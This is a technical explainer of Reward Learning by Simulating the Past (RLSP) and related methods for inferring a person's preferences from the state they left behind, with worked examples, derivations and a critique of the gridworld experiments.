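The same arithmetic limits what the robot can learn when the observed state could have arisen without human action. If the basket stood at the bottom of a slope and two apples rolled into it 60% of the time without help, indifference would give the observed state a probability of at least 0.6. No other explanation can give it a probability above 1, so the evidence against indifference could not exceed a factor of 1.7.

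People seem to reason in a similar way, treating an outcome as evidence of what someone did when it would otherwise have been improbable. *Traces of Our Past*, a review by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), reports that from infancy people associate the creation of order with the presence of an agent. This tendency can disappear or even reverse when gravity or another natural force could have produced the order. The review also reports that people take two identical designs as stronger evidence of copying if the design is inefficient, since people working separately would rarely arrive at the same inefficient design.

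### How the model predicts Alice's actions

For larger worlds, the robot needs a general way to compute Alice's policy. Shah and colleagues use maximum causal entropy, a principle that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Entropy measures unpredictability, and Alice's bonus for keeping her choices random is based on it.

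The word "causal" matters when actions can have random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an agent rewarded for the entropy of whole trajectories would favour actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose Alice has no preferences and can either rest, which has one outcome, or shake a tree, which drops an apple to the left or right with equal probability. Maximising trajectory entropy makes all three outcomes equally likely, so she would shake the tree two thirds of the time. If she maximised causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in her own choices given what she knows when she makes them, she would shake it half the time.

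The policy comes from the *soft Bellman equations*, which run backwards from the last time step. $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in that state:

$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta^{\top}f(s)+\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}$$

An ordinary planner sets $V_t(s)$ to the value of the best action. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials is a soft version of that maximum. It is close to the best value when one action is far better than the rest, and further above it when several actions are good.

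These equations give the probabilities in the three-step example. Let $n$ be the number of apples in the basket. At the end, $V_0(n)=\theta n$, leaving out a constant that affects every action equally. One step earlier, adding an apple leads to a state worth $\theta$ more than resting does, so Alice adds one with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. The value of that earlier state is

$$V_{-1}(n)=2\theta n+\ln(1+e^{\theta})$$

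One more apple at that point is worth $2\theta$, which gives $\sigma(2\theta)$ for the middle step. The same calculation one step earlier gives $\sigma(3\theta)$.

### Improving a guess about the reward

The three-step world has one weight, so the robot could try many values and pick the best. With dozens of features, there are too many combinations to try. Shah and colleagues instead have the robot start from some weights and improve them by *gradient ascent*. The gradient measures how the log-likelihood would change if each weight rose slightly, and the robot moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the log-likelihood. Shah and colleagues call this algorithm *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP).

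The gradient of the log-likelihood is a weighted average over possible pasts:

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\text{ ending in }s_0}p(\tau\mid s_0,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\ln p(\tau\mid\theta)$ is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if the robot had watched Alice follow the past $\tau$. The weight $p(\tau\mid s_0,\theta)$ is the probability of that past, given the observed state and the current guess about her reward. RLSP therefore performs IRL on every past that could have led to $s_0$, weighting each by that probability.

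In a deterministic world, the IRL gradient for one trajectory is the total of each feature along the trajectory minus the total expected under the current weights. In the three-step example, the only feature is the number of apples in the basket. If Alice added an apple at each of the first two steps and then rested, the total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If she rested in the middle, it is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If she rested first, it is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

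At $\theta=0$ those pasts are equally probable, so their average total is 4. The expected total for an Alice who adds or rests at random is 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 3. The gradient is 4 − 3 = 1, so the robot should raise $\theta$. With a step size of 0.25, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.33 and 0.36, and settles near 0.39. At $\theta=0.5$ the average over the consistent pasts is 4.32 and the expected total is 4.54, so the gradient is −0.22 and the robot should lower $\theta$.

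At the peak, the averages agree at about 4.25. Similarly, in ordinary IRL with this model, as Gleave and Toyer describe it, the learned reward produces a policy whose expected feature totals match those of the person's demonstrations. RLSP has no demonstrations, so it matches the average over pasts that it reconstructs using the weights it is trying to learn, and that average shifts as the weights change. At $\theta=0$ the robot considers all three pasts equally likely, while at 0.5 it gives about half the probability to the one in which Alice rested last.

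In Gleave and Toyer's derivation of maximum-entropy IRL, the entropy is that of the policy, and the method returns a single set of reward weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) instead describes the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions. RLSP also returns a single set of weights. It averages over possible pasts to account for the robot's uncertainty about what Alice did, but still produces only one estimate of what she wanted.

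### Separating choice from luck

The gradient needs a correction when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose Alice has one step left and can rest or shake a tree, and shaking puts an apple in the basket half the time. At $\theta=0$ she shakes the tree with probability 0.5, so the expected number of apples is 0.25. If she shakes it, the simple difference is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 when an apple falls in and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 when none does. The positive difference suggests that she wants apples and the negative one that she doesn't, even though she made the same choice both times.

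Ziebart and colleagues' gradient compares averages over many demonstrations, and in a large enough set the lucky and unlucky outcomes balance. RLSP needs a gradient for each separate past, so Shah and colleagues derived an exact one that uses the expected result of an action in place of the actual result. Shaking the tree has an expected result of 0.5 apples, so it contributes 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 whether or not an apple falls in. In general, an action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ contributes

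$$g_t(s,a)=f(s)+\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathcal F_{t+1}(s')-\mathcal F_t(s)$$

where $\mathcal F_t(s)$ is the expected total of the features from time $t$ to time 0 for an Alice who is in state $s$ and follows the current policy. The first two terms give the total that she can expect after choosing $a$, and the last gives what she could expect before choosing. An action that leads to more apples than she would get on average pushes the weight on apples up.

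### Summing over pasts without listing them

With five actions available at each step, Alice could have taken 9,765,625 different sequences of actions in just ten steps. RLSP uses *dynamic programming* to avoid listing them all. It computes a result for each state at each time and reuses it for every sequence that passes through that state at that time.

The expected feature totals come first. They run backwards from $\mathcal F_0(s)=f(s)$:

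$$\mathcal F_t(s)=f(s)+\sum_{a,s'}\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathcal F_{t+1}(s')$$

The algorithm then moves forwards from the earlier state. It keeps two quantities for each state, the probability $p_t(s)$ that Alice is there at time $t$ and a running total $G_t(s)$ for the gradient:

$$p_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}p_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)$$

$$G_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[p_t(s)\,g_t(s,a)+G_t(s)\big]$$

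The robot's beliefs about where Alice began provide the starting probabilities, and $G$ starts at zero. Each past that reaches a state brings along the contributions of its actions, in proportion to its probability. Dividing by the total probability of the observed state gives the average:

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\frac{G_0(s_0)}{p_0(s_0)}$$

In the three-step example at $\theta=0$, the backward pass gives $\mathcal F_0(n)=n$, $\mathcal F_{-1}(n)=2n+0.5$, $\mathcal F_{-2}(n)=3n+1.5$ and $\mathcal F_{-3}(n)=4n+3$. Adding an apple therefore contributes 1.5 at the first step, 1 at the second and 0.5 at the third, while resting contributes the same amounts with a minus sign. The forward pass gives these values:

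| Apples | $p$, $G$ after step 1 | $p$, $G$ after step 2 | $p$, $G$ after step 3 | Gradient, $G/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, −0.75 | 0.25, −0.625 | 0.125, −0.375 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0 | 0.375, −0.375 | −1 |
| 2 | – | 0.25, 0.625 | 0.375, 0.375 | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.125, 0.375 | 3 |

The row for two apples gives the gradient of 1 again. The other rows show what the robot would have concluded from a different basket. An empty basket would lower the weight three times as strongly as two apples raise it.

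In a deterministic world with 1,000 states, five actions and ten steps, each pass needs about 50,000 updates for each feature, far fewer than the number of possible action sequences. The computation still requires the robot to list every state and know $\mathcal T$. Lindner and Shah point out that simulating all possible pasts is feasible in gridworlds but not in complex tasks, and their later algorithm samples pasts instead.

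### What the prior adds

Maximising the likelihood alone can fail even in the three-step world. If the robot finds three apples, the likelihood is $\sigma(3\theta)\,\sigma(2\theta)\,\sigma(\theta)$, which rises towards 1 as $\theta$ grows but has no maximum. Gradient ascent would keep raising the weight forever, because a stronger desire for apples always explains Alice's full morning of work slightly better.

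Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, which makes weights near its centre more plausible than extreme ones. A prior centred on zero with variance $v$ adds $-\theta/v$ to the gradient, pulling each weight towards zero in proportion to its size. With $v=1$, the estimate from three apples settles at about 0.84, and the estimate from two apples drops from 0.39 to 0.27. Each of these is a *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate, the most probable value under the posterior.

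The prior also determines weights that the observed state leaves open. If the likelihood doesn't depend on a feature, only the prior acts on its weight, which stays at zero. The prior also matters when two features always change together. Suppose the trees don't regrow their fruit, so every apple that enters the basket leaves a tree. Alice would then behave the same way whether she wanted apples in baskets or off trees, and the likelihood depends only on the difference between the two weights. If the best difference is 0.4, the Gaussian prior favours +0.2 on apples in the basket and −0.2 on apples on trees, because that split keeps both weights small. The robot therefore infers a reward for emptying trees, although a plain liking for full baskets would explain Alice's behaviour equally well.

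The split makes no difference for harvesting. It would matter if the robot could clear a tree without filling a basket, for example by knocking the apples to the ground, because half of the inferred preference would reward that too.

### Keeping the whole posterior

A single estimate of $\theta$ doesn't show how uncertain the robot should be. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the most probable $\theta$ after seeing two apples is 0.27, but the posterior probability that $\theta$ is negative is still about 28%. A robot that acts on 0.27 alone would harvest as readily as one that was certain Alice liked apples.

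Shah and colleagues also describe a variant that approximates the whole posterior by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a way of drawing samples from a distribution without computing all of it. The algorithm starts with weights drawn from the prior. It proposes new weights a short random distance away, solves the soft Bellman equations for them and computes the likelihood times the prior. It accepts the new weights if this product is higher than before, and otherwise accepts them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. After many rounds, the distribution of the weights it has visited approximates the posterior.

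In the three-step world with a prior variance of 1, the algorithm would always accept a proposal to move from 0 to 0.5. It would accept a move from 0 to −0.5 about 39% of the time, so some of its samples would represent an Alice who dislikes apples.

Each proposal requires the algorithm to plan again for Alice. Shah and colleagues save some computation by starting from the previous solution, but in initial experiments the sampler was still slower and noisier than RLSP, and they did not test it further. They had also reduced the samples to their mean before using them, which discards most of the posterior's information about uncertainty. In the three-step world, the mean is about 0.36, which is no more informative than the MAP estimate about the chance that $\theta$ is negative.

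The variant resembles *Bayesian IRL*, which infers a distribution over rewards from observed behaviour. Gleave and Toyer describe Bayesian IRL as hard to scale and note that, as of 2022, researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments. RLSP's speed is therefore a good reason to prefer it for finding an estimate, but the posterior is more useful for deciding whether to act on that estimate. Shah and colleagues suggest using the posterior either to choose cautious policies or to find features with uncertain weights and ask Alice about them.

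### The state as an implicit choice

Jeon and colleagues turn their reading of the observed state as Alice's implicit choice into a different likelihood. The value of a state is the average total reward of the pasts that end in it, with every such past weighted equally, and the Boltzmann rule turns those values into probabilities:

$$P(s_0\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\bar R_\theta(s_0)\big)}{\sum_{s}\exp\big(\beta\,\bar R_\theta(s)\big)}$$

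where $\bar R_\theta(s)$ is that average. They describe the result as almost the same as the original, except that it sums over trajectories inside the exponent. In the three-step world the change is large enough to alter the answer. The pasts that end with 0, 1, 2 and 3 apples have average totals of 0, 2, 4 and 6, so with $\beta=1$ the probability of two apples is

$$P(2\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{4\theta}}{1+e^{2\theta}+e^{4\theta}+e^{6\theta}}$$

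This gives likelihoods of about 0.09 at $\theta=-0.5$, 0.25 at 0 and 0.24 at 0.5. With equal priors on those values, the posteriors are 0.15, 0.44 and 0.41, so the best explanation is now that Alice is indifferent to apples, whereas under RLSP it was that she liked them. The peak of the likelihood also moves from about $\theta=0.39$ to about $\theta=0.21$.

The formulas differ in what they assume about an indifferent Alice. In RLSP, she acts at random and ends up more often in states that many pasts lead to. Under the implicit-choice formula, she is equally likely to leave the world in any state, however hard it is to reach. If there are 100 possible states, a full basket that she could produce only through four exact moves in a row has a probability of 1% under the implicit-choice formula, instead of 0.16% under RLSP. The implicit-choice formula therefore ignores how unlikely the full basket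 is to arise by chance, which is what made her effort informative. RLSP's sum better describes someone who acts step by step, while the implicit-choice formula might suit someone who pictures the finished result and then reliably carries it out.

Jeon and colleagues give many kinds of evidence a common form. If pieces of evidence are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their likelihoods. For example, it could combine the basket with a demonstration from Alice or with her decision to switch the robot off. RLSP's likelihood is also a probability given a reward, so the robot could include it in the product and keep the evidence from effort.

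### Inferring a target instead of weights

Psychologists have used a sum over pasts to model how people read physical evidence. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people pictures of rooms on a 7-by-7 grid. Each room had up to three doors, three corners someone might have been heading for, and a small pile of cookie crumbs the person had dropped on the way. Participants judged which corner the person was heading for and, if there were several doors, which one the person had used.

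The researchers' model generates efficient but slightly variable paths from each door to each corner and assumes that the crumbs were equally likely to fall anywhere along a path. It then adds up how well the paths explain the crumbs. Over 23 rooms, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with people's average judgments, and people tended to be unsure in the same rooms where the model's predictions were uncertain. This supports the sum over pasts as a description of how people judge such scenes. It is weaker evidence that RLSP infers real goals accurately, because the study compared the model with people's guesses and not with what anyone had wanted.

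An interrupted task is closer to Alice's basket. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes one in which someone stacks letter blocks to spell a word but has to leave early, for instance because of a fire alarm. From the blocks, the observer must infer which word the person was spelling and which blocks they had touched. RLSP assumes that the observed state comes at the end of a fixed number of steps, but this model allows pasts of any length and lets the observed state fall partway through the task.

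Chandra and colleagues' method also finds relevant pasts more efficiently. The earlier crumb model simulated people from the door and discarded every path that didn't fit the evidence, which took more than 300,000 simulated paths per goal in a 7-by-7 grid. The newer method starts at the observed state and traces paths backwards, so every path passes through that state. They report comparable results from 10 samples per goal. In the block task, the 10-sample estimate was 0.36 away from their 1,000-sample estimate, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The older method scored 0.99. Ten samples therefore give a much better estimate than the older method did, but still a rough one for a task as complicated as spelling.

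Chandra and colleagues assume that the person is trying to reach one goal state. The observer can therefore consider the possibility that Alice wanted exactly two apples, which RLSP's weights on apple counts cannot express. Suppose that she adds one apple per step until she reaches her target, and that the robot is equally likely to see the basket at any point from start to finish. If her target is two, the basket could hold zero, one or two apples, so the robot would see two with probability 1/3. For targets of three, four and five, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. If the robot sees two apples and those four targets have equal priors, there is about a 35% chance that Alice had finished and a 65% chance that she wanted more. If the robot considers every target from two to ten, the chance that she had finished falls to 22%.

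Both figures depend on the assumption that the robot is no more likely to see a finished basket than any other stage of the work. If Alice stops at her target and leaves the basket where it is for the rest of the day, the robot will usually arrive after she has finished, so two apples will more often mean that she wanted only two.

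## Testing the inference in small worlds

An inferred goal is hard to test in the state it was inferred from. The reward that best explains why Alice left the world in $s_0$ usually ranks $s_0$ very highly, so a robot that starts there can often do well by staying still. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. An experimenter who sees a motionless robot can't tell whether it has inferred Alice's goal or learned nothing.

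Shah and colleagues therefore built five gridworlds in which the best behaviour requires the robot to move. They designed the worlds to show what RLSP can and can't do, so the results don't estimate how often the method would work elsewhere.

### How the suite works

Each world has a true reward, a specified reward that omits part or all of it, an earlier state and an observed state. In four of the worlds, the specified reward rewards the robot for reaching a door but omits something else Alice cares about, such as keeping a vase intact, and in the apple world it omits the entire true reward.

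The robot uses RLSP to infer weights $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ from $s_0$ and then adds the specified weights:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how much the instruction counts, and Shah and colleagues tune it for every method they compare. The robot plans with $\theta_{\text{final}}$, and the experimenters work out how much true reward its policy $\pi$ can expect, as a share of what the best policy $\pi^*$ would earn:

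$$\text{score}(\pi)=\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)}{J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*)}$$

They also inspect the inferred weights by eye. In their main comparison, they mark each method as a success, a failure or something in between, without listing the scores.

The experiments compare RLSP with three simpler methods: following the specified reward alone, the deviation penalty and relative reachability. RLSP has an advantage over all three in this comparison because only it uses the earlier state. In the apple world, for example, only RLSP takes into account that the basket was empty when Alice began.

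### Harvesting without an instruction

The apple world is the cleanest test in the suite because $\theta_{\text{spec}}=0$. This makes $\theta_{\text{final}}$ equal to $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ whatever $\lambda$ is, so if the robot harvests, neither the instruction nor the choice of $\lambda$ can be the reason. In a world with a door, part of the robot's good behaviour comes from the instruction, and a well-chosen $\lambda$ may account for more of it.

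From the two apples in the basket, RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in baskets, a negative weight on apples on trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. With these weights, the robot harvested apples. The three simpler methods failed to make it harvest, because a zero reward favours no policy and neither penalty can make harvesting score better than inaction.

According to Lindner and Shah, the true reward gives a weight of 1 to apples in the basket and 0 to the other features, so the weights on trees and on carrying are spurious. The weight on trees is expected, because every apple that enters the basket has left a tree. Shah and colleagues don't explain the weight on carrying, but it may follow from the gradient. Every past that fills the basket includes steps on which Alice carries an apple, and an indifferent Alice would spend fewer steps carrying one, so RLSP raises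 the weight.

These errors did no harm in the apple world, but a larger weight on carrying would have done harm. Let $b$ be the weight on an apple in the basket, $-t$ the weight on an apple on a tree and $c$ the weight on carrying one. Picking an apple raises the reward per step by $t+c$, and dropping it into the basket changes the reward by $b-c$. With $b=0.5$, $t=0.3$ and $c=0.1$, each action adds 0.4, so the robot picks the apple and delivers it. With $c=0.7$, picking adds 1.0 but dropping subtracts 0.2, so the robot would do best to hold its last apple forever.

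The linear reward also makes this test easier to pass. A linear reward can't represent a preference for exactly two apples, so RLSP needed to learn little more than the correct sign for the weight on apples in the basket. The harvest is good evidence that RLSP learned that Alice prefers more apples in the basket, but not that it could tell whether she had finished.

The paper also doesn't give the size of the grid, Alice's true horizon or how fast the trees grow new fruit. Without those figures, a reader can't calculate how strong the evidence from two apples was.

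### A battery that someone wanted to use

Alice's work left more of something behind in the apple world, but in the batteries world it used batteries up. The robot can pick up batteries and put them into a toy train, which stops if it runs for ten steps without a new one. Nothing replaces a used battery. The earlier state had two batteries, and in the observed state one remains and the train is still running. The features are the number of batteries, whether the train works, where the train is and whether the robot is at each door. The true reward is higher when the train works and when the robot is at the purple door.

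Shah and colleagues ran two versions. In the easy one, the specified reward equals the true reward, so a robot that follows it succeeds. RLSP's success there shows only that the inferred reward doesn't prevent the robot from succeeding. In the hard version, the specified reward depends only on the door, and a robot that follows it lets the train run out of power.

Both penalties count using a battery as a side effect. In the easy version, they still allow the right behaviour if their weight is small enough that the reward for a working train exceeds the penalty. In the hard version, no weight works, because the robot has no reason to power the train even at zero weight, and any positive weight gives it a reason to leave the battery alone.

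With RLSP, the robot solves both versions. It picks up the remaining battery and then stays at the purple door except to deliver the battery to the train. An Alice who acted at random would seldom carry a battery to a moving train, so the missing battery shows that she was willing to make an irreversible change, which a rule for preserving the world would treat as damage.

RLSP also inferred, wrongly, that Alice dislikes batteries. Shah and colleagues explain that disliking batteries is nearly indistinguishable here from wanting the train to work, because Alice got rid of a battery by powering the train with it. The mistake is harmless as long as the train is the only place to put a battery. If the room had a bin, a robot that disliked batteries enough might throw the last one away and let the train stop. An experimenter could test this by having the robot plan with its inferred weights in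 a room with a bin, but the suite has no such room. The suite tests whether the inferred reward produces good behaviour in the world it came from, which is a weaker requirement than matching what Alice wants.

### Vases and a toy train

Two of the other worlds test whether the robot avoids damage. In the vase room, the shortest route to the purple door runs over a vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that the robot knows this route will break the vase but has no instruction to avoid it. Alice reached her own door without breaking the vase, so RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot walks around. RLSP also infers a small positive weight on standing on carpet, only because Alice's likely routes crossed some. The two penalties being compared with RLSP also protect the vase, so this room doesn't show that RLSP is better.

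The train world adds a toy train that moves along a track by itself and breaks if the robot steps on it. Under the deviation penalty, the robot immediately breaks the train to keep it in place, because the train's position is one of the features and every movement counts as a change. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, because Alice's preferences don't help to explain where the train is, but it puts a negative weight on breaking the train. Relative reachability also protects the train, since the robot can't undo the damage.

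In the fifth world, a vase is so far from Alice's route that its survival is poor evidence of what she wanted, and the RLSP robot breaks it.

The table gives the verdicts from 2019, with a last column for AverageFeatures, a control that Lindner and Shah added in 2021.

| World | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP | AverageFeatures (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
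| Vase room | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Harvests, but less effectively |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds | Not reported |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Infers nothing about vases |

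In the 2019 comparison, RLSP is the only method that succeeds in the apples and hard batteries tasks, where the robot has to make a change that nobody asked for. The penalties do as well as RLSP or better when the robot only has to leave a vase intact.

### Rewarding more of what is already there

Lindner and Shah reran the suite with *Deep RLSP*, their later algorithm that samples possible pasts. They kept the hand-chosen features because a door in these worlds is just a location, and nothing would lead an algorithm that learned its own features to single it out. Deep RLSP produced the desired behaviour in every world where the original algorithm had.

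Their control, AverageFeatures, doesn't simulate the past at all. It assumes that if Alice acted well and ended up in $s_0$, then $s_0$ is probably a good state and the robot should keep the world similar to it. With one observed state, it sets the weights to the feature values in that state, scaled to length 1:

$$\theta=\frac{f(s_0)}{\lVert f(s_0)\rVert}$$

In the apple world, this simple rule also leads the robot to put apples in the basket. It works less well than Deep RLSP because it also rewards the robot for staying where it started, so the robot avoids the farthest tree.

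Before scaling, the robot earns 2 per step for each apple in the basket and 1 per step for being on its starting square. Suppose the episode lasts ten steps and the trees replace picked apples at once, so the number of apples on them never changes. A trip to a near tree keeps the robot off its starting square for four steps and puts a third apple in the basket for the remaining six, so the robot loses 4 and gains 2 × 6 = 12. A trip to a far tree takes eight steps and leaves two steps with the extra apple, so the robot loses 8 and gains 4. The robot should make only the near trip, whereas a robot rewarded only for apples would gain from either.

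AverageFeatures harvests because its reward, like RLSP's, is linear. If each apple in the basket is worth 2 per step, two apples are worth 4 and three are worth 6. The rule therefore rewards more of whatever the observed state contains, which in the apple world happens to be what Alice wanted.

This weakens the apple result as evidence for simulating the past. A robot can harvest in that world without considering what Alice did, although it harvests better if it does. The other worlds provide stronger evidence. In the batteries world, AverageFeatures gives batteries a positive weight because one remains, wrongly implying that the robot shouldn't use them up. RLSP does better because it accounts for how a battery could have disappeared.

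AverageFeatures' failure in the vase room is weaker evidence against it. Lindner and Shah attribute the failure to a quirk in the features, which count broken vases. The count in $s_0$ is zero, so the weight is zero and the robot ignores vases. They expect AverageFeatures would succeed with a feature that counted unbroken vases. RLSP doesn't depend on that choice. If the number of vases is fixed, a penalty of 1 per broken vase differs from a reward of 1 per unbroken vase only by a constant, which changes neither Alice's predicted behaviour nor the robot's.

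In the rerun, Lindner and Shah also help the robot. In this version $\lambda$ multiplies the inferred reward, and because they know that the specified reward alone leads to bad behaviour, they can raise $\lambda$ from zero until the robot's behaviour changes. A robot outside the experiment wouldn't know its instructions were faulty. The apple world avoids this problem too, since any positive $\lambda$ scales the whole reward and leaves the best policies the same.

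### What a sound test needs

A test should first establish how well a robot can score without inferring anything. In the apple world, a robot that stands still keeps earning true reward for the two apples already in the basket. Suppose an episode lasts twelve steps and the best policy adds an apple at every third step. It earns 46 in total, while standing still earns 24, or 52% of the optimum. A robot that adds one apple at the third step and then stops earns 34, or 74%. Measuring from inaction instead of from zero gives a clearer picture:

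$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\text{idle})}{J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{true}}(\text{idle})}$$

On this scale, standing still scores 0%, adding one apple scores 45% and the best policy scores 100%. Starting the robot with an empty basket would have a similar effect but would also remove the evidence. The worlds with a door better meet the requirement that inaction score badly, because a robot that stands still never reaches the door. In the apple world, inaction is worse than harvesting but still earns something. The deviation penalty serves as a do-nothing control there.

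The suite has no proper random control. A robot with a zero reward behaves arbitrarily, but Shah and colleagues don't report its average score over many runs. A more demanding control would give the robot random weights and let it plan with them. If the weights on apples in the basket and apples on trees came independently from the same distribution, moving an apple into the basket would raise the reward half the time, so a single success in the apple world isn't very surprising. RLSP's record across several worlds is more convincing, because random weights would rarely suit all of them.

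Controls that copy the state should use the same information as RLSP. The deviation penalty and AverageFeatures use only $s_0$, while RLSP also uses $s_{-T}$. A fairer control, which neither paper includes, would reward the robot for continuing the change between the two states, with weights $f(s_0)-f(s_{-T})$. In the apple world, the basket went from zero apples to two, so the robot would be rewarded for adding more. In the hard batteries world, the count fell from two to one, so the robot would be rewarded for getting rid of the last battery, and the train is the only place to put it. This control could therefore pass both of the tests that only RLSP passed in 2019, without any model of Alice's choices. It would fail in the vase room, where the number of broken vases never changed, so the weight on broken vases would be zero.

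The most useful addition would be a second apple world in which apples fell into the basket without Alice's help. In the three-step example, Alice can add an apple or rest at each step. If a chute also drops two apples into the basket whatever she does, a robot that knows about the chute and finds two apples can work out that Alice added none. With equal priors on weights of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the posterior probabilities become about 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. Without the chute, the probabilities after finding two apples were 0.17, 0.38 and 0.45.

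The observed state is identical in the two versions, but a robot that reasons about the past should harvest in only one of them. AverageFeatures and the rule that continues the change would each infer the same weights in both versions. The toy train is the closest test in the suite, because it moves without Alice's help and RLSP correctly gives its position no weight. But it doesn't test whether RLSP can discount something that looks like Alice's work.

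An experimenter would also need many observed states for each goal, because a Boltzmann-rational person with a fixed goal can leave many different states behind. The suite has only one observed state per world, set by Shah and colleagues. In the three-step world without the chute, if Alice put a weight of 0.5 on apples, she would finish with zero or one about 18% of the time, and RLSP would wrongly infer that she dislikes them. If she didn't care about apples, she would finish with two or three half the time, and RLSP would wrongly infer that she likes them. One state per world isn't enough to measure how often either mistake occurs.

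## What must be assumed about the past, and what goes wrong

In the gridworld comparison, RLSP had correct information about where Alice started, how many steps she had taken and how her world worked. A robot that finds a half-filled basket in a real orchard has to guess all of this, as well as how Alice makes decisions. Some wrong guesses only weaken the inference, but others lead the robot to the opposite of what she wants.

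### Where Alice started

Shah and colleagues reran their experiments with a uniform prior over the earlier state $s_{-T}$, which treats every state as an equally likely starting point. In the apple world, the robot still harvested well, but the weight on apples in baskets was smaller, though still positive. They explain that the basket might already have held one or two apples, in which case Alice picked fewer and must have been less interested in them.

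The three-step example suggests that this result was not guaranteed. Suppose the basket was equally likely to start with zero, one or two apples. Finding two at the end then rules out only that Alice added three. With equal priors on $\theta=-0.5$, 0 and 0.5, the posterior probabilities are about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the robot slightly favours the hypothesis that she dislikes apples. When the basket was known to have started empty, it favoured the hypothesis that she likes them.

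The same thing happens whenever apples can go into the basket but not come out, and every starting count is equally likely. A final count of two then shows only that Alice added at most two apples. The basket alone therefore can't explain why the weight stayed positive in the gridworld. Shah and colleagues don't say what does, but the trees are a likely source, because they regrow their fruit, so a missing apple suggests that somebody picked one recently.

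They conclude that a designer doesn't need to be particularly careful in choosing this prior. That seems too optimistic when the basket is the main evidence. If the robot's prior is 80% that the basket started empty, 10% that it started with one apple and 10% that it started with two, the posteriors become 0.23, 0.37 and 0.40, and a liking for apples is again the best explanation. A uniform prior doesn't support that inference here, but a rough idea of how baskets usually start is enough to restore it.

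For the far-away vase, the robot behaved better when RLSP was not told where Alice had started. When RLSP was given her actual start, the bottom left corner, it put almost no weight on broken vases, and the robot broke this one. With a uniform prior over starting states, RLSP also allows for Alice having begun at the purple door, from which the shortest route to the black door would have broken the vase. The intact vase is then evidence that she took care to avoid it, so the robot walks around it. In the ordinary vase room, the uniform prior also removed the spurious preference for carpets.

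The extra evidence about the far-away vase is slight. Suppose one starting point in ten puts the vase in Alice's way, and from there she breaks it 60% of the time if she is careless and 5% of the time if she is careful. The vase survives with probability 0.94 if she is careless and 0.995 if she is careful, so finding it intact favours care by a factor of only 1.06. That can be enough to make the robot go around the vase if the detour barely reduces its reward. But the robot was lucky, because Alice really did start in the corner, and her route revealed nothing about her attitude to vases. By the same reasoning, the robot would have protected a piñata that she wanted somebody to smash.

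### How long she worked

RLSP uses the horizon $T$ both for the number of steps Alice took and for how far ahead she planned. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many IRL algorithms also assume that the person's horizon or, equivalently, her discount factor is known. An observer can at least count the steps in a demonstration, but can't tell from a basket how long anybody worked on it.

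Shah and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong horizon by giving RLSP different values of $T$ and measuring how much true reward the robot earned over a fixed number of steps. They used the uniform prior over starting states because, with a known start, Alice often could not have reached the observed state in the assumed time.

Performance fell when the assumed horizon was too short. Shah and colleagues explain that one or two actions could serve many different goals, so the robot stays uncertain about Alice's reward. In the apple example with a single step, either the basket started with two apples and Alice rested, or it started with one and she added another. If both starts are equally likely, the probabilities of these two histories add up to the same total for every $\theta$, so the robot learns nothing.

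Assuming too long a horizon affected prohibitions and tasks differently. RLSP still inferred correctly what the robot should not do. Suppose Alice has a 5% chance of breaking a vase at each step if she doesn't care about it and a 0.1% chance if she does. The vase is about 1.7 times as likely to survive ten steps if she cares, and about 150 times as likely to survive 100 steps. A robot that sees an intact vase and overestimates the horizon is therefore too sure that she cares, but the mistake makes it more careful with the vase.

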